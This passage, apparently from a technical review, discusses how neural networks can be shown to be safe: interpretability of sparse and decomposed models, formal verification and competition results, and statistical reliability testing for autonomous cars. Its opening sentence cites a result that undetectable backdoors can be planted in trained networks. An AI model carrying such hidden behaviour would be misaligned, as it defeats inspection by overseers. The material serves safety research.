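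Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a network can plant behaviour in it that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the network. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to detect.

### Networks trained to be readable

Kurd and Kelly hoped for designs in which each parameter has a meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithm that a trained network uses, have recently come closer to this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can follow them.

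Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it could still solve the task, fixing the activity of the removed parts at its average value. They call what remains a circuit. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss. Removing only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

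One circuit of nine connections closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that they began with. One neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

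Another circuit is more important for premise 3, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict an error. The model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and chooses two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit distinguishes a simple list from a nested one. But two opening brackets among 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one.

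The complete model made this mistake when Gao and colleagues tested it on longer lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed on such lists. Researchers worked out this generalisation failure from the network's internal connections and then confirmed it by testing, which would be impossible if premise 3 were true.

However, the method has so far worked only on a small scale. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some parts of the string circuit also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the explanation of them holds for the task but not for every input. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. In preliminary work, they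 link a sparse model to an existing dense one, which might avoid this problem if the sparse model is a faithful substitute.

### What single weights do

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the weight may have other roles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when a weight matters across all the text a model normally processes. They set one weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed most, and asked another language model to write a short rule for when these changes occur. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

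They then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excluded the empty rule that a weight always matters. For the "import" weight, the rule accounted for all of the damage. They repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably.

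| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

For 12.0% of the Pythia weights, the rule passed on the text from which the language model had derived it, but almost none of these rules also passed on fresh samples. An inspector can therefore easily mistake a coincidence in the examples for an explanation of a weight.

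The figures may underestimate how many weights have a describable role, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meaning or to something much earlier in the text. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates before this stricter test by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. But a rule that passes may still miss a quarter of the weight's effect. It also describes when the weight matters, not what it does, which is less than an engineer would expect to know about a line of code. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also cite a warning from Drori, who trained the two story models, that sparse circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that a circuit could be easy to read but not show how the full model works.

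### Splitting dense networks into parts

The low figures for dense models do not prove that these models have no readable structure. A single weight may just be the wrong thing to look at. Take a layer with two inputs and the outputs 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂, and suppose that in practice the inputs are always either equal or opposite. We can write its weights as a sum of two parts:

- Part A has the outputs 2x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂.
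- Part B has the outputs x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂.

For the input (1, 1), part A gives (4, 4) and part B gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), part A gives (0, 0) and part B gives (2, −2). Each part handles one of these inputs, and removing the other part doesn't change the output for that input. The weight 3 in the original layer is the sum of 2 from part A and 1 from part B, so it has no separate function.

Parameter decomposition searches a trained network for such parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three conditions: the parts must add up to the original parameters, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible. The method assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by addition, as in the example. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reports that this is approximately true of the networks it studies, but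 leaves open whether it holds for realistic ones.

A useless set of parts could still meet these conditions. Someone could invent a separate part for each training example that reproduces the network's output on that example, plus one last part that makes them all sum to the required total. This would be a lookup table of the training data, and we could not use it to predict what the network does with a new input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that any combination of the unneeded parts can be removed without changing the output. The invented parts would fail this requirement because they would interfere with one another.

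Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 simple parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. At a typical position in the text, the model needed only 205 of these. Many parts were active on recognisable kinds of text, and the researchers traced how groups of them predict gendered pronouns and closing brackets. They also edited one part by hand so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, but the edit shows that the researchers understood the part well enough to change it for an intended effect.

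The decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned. With all its parts in place, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the parts judged necessary for each prediction, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Removing the supposedly unneeded parts is not always harmless, either. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the combination of removals that changed the model's predictions most. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most about 11, so removing parts that the method had classed as irrelevant could change the predictions far more than replacing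 them with uniform probabilities would.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness may be too much to ask, because such a search can exploit random noise in ways that would almost never matter in practice. This is reasonable for understanding typical behaviour, but an engineer who wants to ignore 98% of the parts when arguing that a system is safe would have to show that those parts are irrelevant on every input covered by the requirement. The researchers also describe their explanations as incomplete, because the explanations trace which parts influence which others but do not reproduce the calculation.

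### Finding faults and ruling them out

None of these results supports a claim about all inputs. Gao and colleagues checked their circuits mainly on hand-written tasks, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used new text of the same kind as before. In their search, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the parts they removed, not the inputs. Even for the bracket circuit, proving that the model always closes short nested lists correctly would require showing that the rest of the network never interferes. The networks are also small. The 67-million-parameter model is about a thousandth the size of the largest LLaMA2 model.

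Premise 3 is therefore not true of every network, because researchers have deduced a generalisation failure in a small network from its parameters. It still fairly describes what engineers can do with large dense networks. They can occasionally find a fault by inspection, but they cannot show that no others exist, which they would need to do to meet a safety requirement.

Premise 3 also covers cases where training stops at a poor set of parameter values. Better interpretability may not help much here, because understanding one set of values does not show whether a better one exists. But a safety requirement concerns how the network behaves, and a mathematical proof about its outputs can start from the parameter values without anyone understanding what each one does.

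## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every input in a given region. For a neural network, the proof takes the parameter values as given, so it is valid whether training ended at a global optimum or a poor local one. If such proofs were practical for the networks used to steer cars or answer questions, premise 4 would be false, and the first three premises would matter much less.

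### A proof by hand

The two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x) fitted both examples exactly in the earlier discussion of local optima. Suppose its output must not exceed 2 for any input between −1 and 1. Trying inputs one by one cannot prove that the network meets this requirement, because there are infinitely many of them.

Interval arithmetic replaces the single input with the whole input range and calculates bounds on each neuron's output. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 3. This result is inconclusive because the bound of 3 is too high to prove the requirement, but no input produces an output of 3. The first neuron reaches its maximum only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

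Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. From 0 to 1 the second neuron outputs 0, so the total is at most 1. From −1 to 0 the first neuron outputs 0, so the total is at most 2. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. If the limit had been 1.5, x = −1 would be a counterexample, since the output there is 2.

The calculation works just as well for a badly trained network. With both weights at 0.5, the same network is at a spurious local minimum of the earlier task, but its interval bound is 1, which is enough to prove that it meets the requirement, without splitting.

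Modern tools use tighter bounds than intervals. When a neuron's weighted input z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), its output never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). For the two neurons in the example, these lines are (x + 1)/2 and 1 − x. Their sum is 1.5 − x/2, which is at most 2 for inputs between −1 and 1. This proves the requirement without a split, because both lines are functions of the same x. The bound is still loose in the middle of the range. At x = 0 it allows an output of 1.5 when the true output is 0, and in a deep network this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

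### Why the number of cases can double with each neuron

Verifiers therefore combine bounds with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. The tool first computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound meets the requirement, the property is proved for that region. Otherwise the tool looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the region and repeats the procedure on each part. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on branch and bound with straight-line bounds.

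A tool can split the range of an input, as in the example, or split on whether a neuron is on or off. Once it has fixed every neuron in a ReLU network as on or off, the network is a linear function, and its exact maximum is easy to compute. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so ten neurons give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice the number is usually far smaller, because many neurons stay on (or off) throughout a small region and the tool can often discard a large group of cases with a single bound. The order of the splits also affects the running time. Davis (2026) reports that two verifiers became consistently faster when they checked the effect of a split before choosing it.

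Whether engineers can prove that a network meets a requirement depends on its parameter values as well as the function they produce, because two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Suppose a neuron's weighted input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is then always on, so a verifier doesn't need to consider the on and off cases separately. Replacing its output with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) doesn't change the network's behaviour, but adds two neurons that are on for some inputs and off for others. A tool called Relusplitter makes existing networks harder to verify by similarly turning neurons whose on/off state is settled into ones whose state is not. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks in the 2025 competition, the best verifier settled 77.7% of the cases and the next best 35%.

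### Collision avoidance and a hardness proof

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and tested their verifier, Reluplex, on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks described in the previous section. Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows why the problem is hard. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

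If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 when the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is false and 0 when it is true. The network has one such neuron for each clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also bring this output to 1, even when no true-or-false values would. A second output therefore adds up ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) over all the variables, which gives zero if every input is 0 or 1 and a positive number if any input lies between them. Proving that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is zero means proving that no true-or-false values satisfy every clause. A fast verifier that never failed would therefore solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, just as fast.

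Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. If NP differs from coNP, as conjectured, some requirements that hold have no short proof. But this again concerns the worst case. Kaulen and colleagues describe 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three tools gave the right answer for all of them.

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, each a physical quantity, so engineers can write requirements that cover whole ranges of situations. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is dangerously close. Researchers have used ten such properties to test verifiers. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which gives 186 cases. The first attempts took from seconds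 to days, and some never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Premise 4 is false for networks like these. A successful proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated range, which no number of tests could do. If the proof fails, engineers get a specific encounter in which the network breaks the rule, and they can compare the network's advice with the original table.

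### What verifiers can settle today

In the competition, each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, was the clear winner in 2025. The table gives its results on six sets of cases.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
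|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
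| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 17 | 1 | 100% |

These shares are not success rates for typical problems. The designers of the ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets removed cases that a simple method could already prove, which lowers the shares. But the α,β-CROWN team designed those three sets itself, and most teams tune their tools to the competition, so an engineer with a new network may get worse results.

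*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a larger contest with 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 cases. α,β-CROWN won again. The largest network was still VGG16, and most sets still had a total time limit of six hours or less.

VGG16 has 138 million parameters, which is within the range of the image and language models from 2013 to 2018 that Biedrzycki and colleagues listed. But a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 case, some of which let only a single pixel vary, but failed on more than a third of the cases for two transformers less than a thousandth as large. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers of the ViT set had to make its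 networks shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. The largest LLaMA2 language model has about 900,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two transformers.

### Requirements without a formula

Even faster verifiers could not prove requirements that nobody can state formally. The requirement "detect every pedestrian" applies to images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula that decides from the pixel values which images those are. Such a formula could replace the network. The requirement that a language model "never give harmful medical advice" has the same problem.

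Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness instead. They choose an image x₀ and show that the network's answer stays the same, or nearly the same, for every image x whose pixel values all differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε. In the ViT set, ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. Each of the 3,072 values can go up or down a step or stay the same, so one proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. That is far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. The proof does not cover an image in which the same pedestrian stands a pace further to the left.

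Properties can also be proved for other changes to the input, but usually only when the changes are tiny. In the competition's MetaRoom set, the task is to determine whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera on an indoor robot moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

For language, it is unclear even what counts as a small change. The safeNLP networks decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A larger language model first turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the property covers a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647 of the 1,080 boxes. These may matter less than their number suggests because, according to Flinkow and colleagues, the points near a sentence may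 not correspond to any other valid sentence. The proofs also leave out the larger model, which could turn an unusual rewording into numbers outside the box.

### An attempt with a small robot car

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) report trying to verify their own network, which steered a toy-sized robot car along a road made of Lego plates. The network received a camera image and returned the coordinates of the centre of the track. To make verification easier, the researchers shrank the images to 112 × 112 pixels, removed the colour and kept the network to about 234,000 parameters. They had 385 images.

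The property was local robustness, meaning that a small change to an image should move the predicted point by no more than a set distance. This is a weak requirement, because a network that always returned the same point would meet it but could not follow a bend in the road.

Even so, the researchers did not obtain a proof. They found α,β-CROWN unsuitable, without modification, for networks that output coordinates instead of a class. Of the four other verifiers they could install through a common interface, two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". Another tool, NNV, computed bounds on the output for one example image. When pixel values could change by 0.001 (apparently on a scale from 0 to 1), the bounds on the horizontal coordinate were 9 and 107. When pixel values could change by 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image.

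Bukhari and colleagues take these bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. The bounds alone do not prove this, because a loose calculation would give the same result for a stable network, just as interval arithmetic gave 3 for a network whose output never exceeds 2. Proving it would take actual images within those limits for which the predicted point moves a long way.

Some of these obstacles may disappear as tools improve. For example, Bukhari and colleagues describe max-pooling, an operation in VGG16, as typically too complicated for verification, but several tools now handle it. Their main conclusion does not depend on the tools. They could not describe in general which images the network should be robust for, so they could only state the property for images they already had, which gives no real guarantee for new ones.

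### Rounding errors and false proofs

A proof usually treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum is rounded back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

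In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of a millionth. The choice mattered most for SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On the safeNLP set, the judges penalised 21 of its answers under the strict rule and 403 with the tolerance. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and changed the rules again, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still have no answer valid for every implementation.

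Engineers can reduce the problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 1.99 instead of 2, if they can show that rounding adds less than the difference. Some verifiers include rounding errors in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third in both years, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers can also contain mistakes. One set in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples. NeuralSAT, the runner-up that year, reported 12 of them as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. On the CIFAR-100 set, NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved, but α,β-CROWN had returned counterexamples to 29, so their results conflicted on at least 19. For larger networks, NNV's developers had added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

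α,β-CROWN had no penalties in 2025, but a clean record in a competition is still only test evidence about the verifier. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is itself a program that its developers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. A tool that claims a violation has to supply the counterexample, whereas a tool that claims a proof does not yet have to supply anything that others can check. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. With them, an engineer would need to trust only a simple checking program instead of the whole verifier.

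### Training with the requirement in mind

Ordinary training takes no account of the requirement, so it is not surprising that the resulting networks often violate it or resist proof. Flinkow and colleagues propose including the requirement in the loss. Their method handles requirements of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output must satisfy this condition". It converts the condition into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. If the output must not exceed 2, for instance, the penalty for an output of 2.3 could be 0.3. At each step, a gradient search looks for the input in the region with the largest penalty, and training minimises

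λ × ordinary loss + (1 − λ) × largest penalty found,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The condition can be a combination of several statements, such as "advise a weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right turn". Flinkow and colleagues report that the method was effective for handwritten digits and for a network that controls a glider drone.

The result still needs verification, because the search for the worst input is heuristic and can miss it. Bukhari and colleagues trained a second version of their navigation network with a similar penalty. This version satisfied the constraint much more often on deliberately altered images, but NNV's bounds were no tighter for it than for the first version.

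Certified training uses a proven upper bound on the violation instead of the worst case that a search finds. If training brings this bound below the limit, the bound proves that the network stays within the limit. This reduces accuracy, because the method also penalises networks that are safe but have loose bounds.

In the two-neuron network with weights w₁ and w₂, for example, the interval bound for inputs between −1 and 1 is |w₁| + |w₂|, which is 3 for the weights 1 and −2. These weights fit both examples exactly and never produce an output above 2. But if training must bring the interval bound down to 2, the best remaining weights are 0.5 and −1.5. The network then outputs 0.5 instead of 1 for the first example and 1.5 instead of 2 for the second, so the loss rises from 0 to 0.5, although the original network already met the requirement. Tighter bounds would avoid this increase, but they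 take more computation at every training step.

Another part of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If one class has an example at 0.5 and another has one at 0.6, no network can classify both correctly and keep both answers unchanged for shifts of up to 0.06, because an input of 0.55 is within 0.06 of both.

The two ViT networks give a rough idea of the accuracy that verifiable networks reach. Their designers trained both on deliberately altered images and added a small interval-bound penalty for one. The networks classify 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 89% for the best network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the true labels in 2016. The ViT networks are very small, so their training can explain only part of this difference.

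### Verifying the whole control loop

Errors in a vehicle's network can harm people through the way the vehicle moves, so engineers can try to prove a requirement about that movement rather than about the network's outputs alone. The proof treats the network as one part of a loop in which each output affects the next input.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Its offset from the centre is x, the network outputs a correction u, and the offset after the next step is x − u. A verifier shows that for every x from 0 to 1, the correction lies between 0.2x and 1.5x, and that the same holds in mirror image on the other side. The new offset is then between −0.5x and 0.8x, so each step brings the car at least 20% closer to the centre. A car that starts within the limit therefore stays within it for ever, even though the proof covers only a single step. The corrections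 can be quite inaccurate (at x = 1, anything from 0.2 to 1.5 will do), so engineers do not need to specify the right output for every input.

Verifiers can already do this for small systems. In one set of problems from the 2025 competition, the verifier must determine whether a control system with two to six measured quantities always stays in a safe region once it is there. α,β-CROWN proved this in six of the 12 cases and refuted it in the other six. In another set, it proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a controller that flies a simplified drone and refuted the other 12.

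These proofs depend on an accurate description of the system's motion. In the drone set, that description is itself a small neural network, trained to approximate the drone's physics. If a gust of wind moves the real car by 0.3 metres per step, the proof above no longer holds, since a car at 1 metre could end up at 1.1.

A closed-loop proof is harder when the controller uses a camera, because the proof then needs a link between the car's position and the pixels. Researchers have built such a link for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and joined it to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands. Six of the seven tools in the 2025 results settled all 60 properties, which concern how closely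 simple linear formulas match the controller. Engineers can use such formulas to analyse the aircraft's path. However, the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so they do not apply to a wet taxiway or a dirty lens if it was never trained to produce one.

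## Statistical testing and the safety case

Engineers can test requirements that they cannot state formally enough to prove. Nobody can write a formula for "detect every pedestrian", for example, but a person can judge whether a network found the pedestrian in a photograph. The rarer the failures must be, the more testing engineers need to do.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

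n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

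For a function that acts on demand, the weakest integrity level in the IET guide allows one failure in ten demands, and 29 demands without a failure are enough to support it. The strictest level covers failure probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Supporting the upper limit takes about 30,000 demands, and supporting the lower one about 300,000. (Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million demands even for the upper limit, because it is loose for error rates close to zero.) For functions assessed by dangerous failures per hour, the tests take much longer:

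| Permitted failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once. They were writing about conventional software, so this limit on testing is not specific to neural networks. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

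Cars are a less extreme case. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

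Fleets are much larger now than when Kalra and Paddock wrote, when Google had 55 test cars. At the same speed and hours, the 3,871 vehicles in Waymo's 2026 recall would drive 275 million miles in about four months and 8.8 billion in about ten years. Distance alone is therefore no longer a decisive obstacle to showing that autonomous cars kill no more often than human drivers.

### What a clean test record assumes

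The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a network never misses a pedestrian by day but misses one in 1,000 at night. If 1% of the test encounters happen at night, the network fails on average once in 100,000 encounters and has a 37% chance of completing a test of 100,000 encounters without a failure. If it does, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 failures in 100,000. On a route where 20% of encounters happen at night, the network fails on average 20 times in 100,000, almost seven times the limit.

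The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second delivers 108,000 in an hour, but the pictures are nearly identical while the car waits at a red light. A tester who counted every picture as a trial would claim a failure rate of at most one in 36,000 after an hour at the lights. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

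Assessors also have to recognise each failure, which can be difficult. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a car's driving system. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on a model of how other drivers would have behaved.

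The type of failure also matters. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A log that records only "four errors" does not distinguish this monitor from one that missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious calculations from such logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### Evidence after retraining

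The trials must also all test the same system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. Retraining replaces the parameter values, so the result is statistically a new product even if the code and nearly all the data stay the same. D'Amour and colleagues found that even a new random seed can change how a network handles unusual inputs. Retraining a network to correct one failure may therefore introduce another that earlier tests had shown to be rare. A developer who retrains every month never has more than a month of driving with the current version, but the fleet described above needs four months.

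Developers may instead try to extrapolate from a falling failure rate, as Butler and Finelli did for a conventional program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six corrections. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Retraining is less orderly than removing bugs, so a trend across retrained networks is even weaker evidence.

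The hazard analysis, the recorded test scenes and the evidence for unchanged conventional parts remain useful after retraining. Developers can run a new network on every recorded scene, although a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. They can also repeat simulated drives easily. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. But simulated miles support a claim about real roads only if the simulator produces the rare situations in which the network fails.

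Assessors can combine such evidence with test results using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with data. Assessors can rarely justify a complete distribution, but they may be able to justify a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the developers reached their safety goal". The conservative method uses whichever distribution consistent with this statement gives the worst result.

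Zhao and colleagues apply it to the human fatality rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose the goal, ε, is a hundredth of that rate, and assessors are 90% confident that the car meets it. In the worst case, the car's true rate is ε with a probability of 90% and just above p with a probability of 10%. The odds that the car is no worse than a human driver then start at 9 to 1. Since a mile without a death is slightly more likely with the safer car, n such miles multiply the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the car needs

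n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of the 275 million above. If the assessors were only 10% confident at the start, the odds would begin at 1 to 9 and the car would need 476 million miles. However many miles it drives, the method never supports a claim stricter than ε, because nothing the assessors believed beforehand justifies one.

This reduction in testing helps less when the limit is very strict. By the same formula, a system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would need 86,000 years of testing instead of 340,000 if assessors were 90% confident beforehand that its rate was at most 10⁻¹¹. A test of a million hours would increase the odds that the system meets its limit by only 0.1%. To reach 95% confidence with that test, the assessors would have to be almost 95% confident before it began, so the claim would depend almost entirely on whatever justified that confidence.

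The method can also carry evidence from one version to the next. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) analyses this kind of reasoning, which certification bodies already accept under names like "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent". Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, Zhao and colleagues find that it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds what the old version needed because, in the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous, which no number of miles driven by the old version can rule out.

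If only the random seed has changed, assessors have no reason to expect either version to be safer, so a confidence of 50% seems fair. The formula then requires about 300 million miles, more than the 275 million that the rule of three requires with no earlier evidence. The assessors would do better to ignore the old miles and justify their initial confidence in the new version separately. They could base that confidence on a safety monitor that they have verified and that retraining does not change.

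### Safety cases around an unverified network

A safety case does not always have to show that each part of a system is correct. Engineers can test a network's behaviour, control how it is developed, restrict where it operates and surround it with conventional parts.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, connect the first two of these measures to the failure rates that safety engineers use. They weight a classifier's errors by how often each input occurs in use, which gives the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Good data, careful training and formal proofs provide some initial confidence that this probability is low, and failure-free operation then increases that confidence by the Bayesian method above.

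One of their examples uses a proof of local robustness to bound the error rate. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same in a small interval around each correctly classified example. If these intervals cover 99% of the range, the error rate is at most 1%, provided that the right answer also stays the same within each interval and the verifier has no bugs. Assessors express their doubt about these assumptions as a confidence below 100% in the bound. The calculation would be little use for a car's camera, because the regions around stored photographs contain almost none of the images the car will receive.

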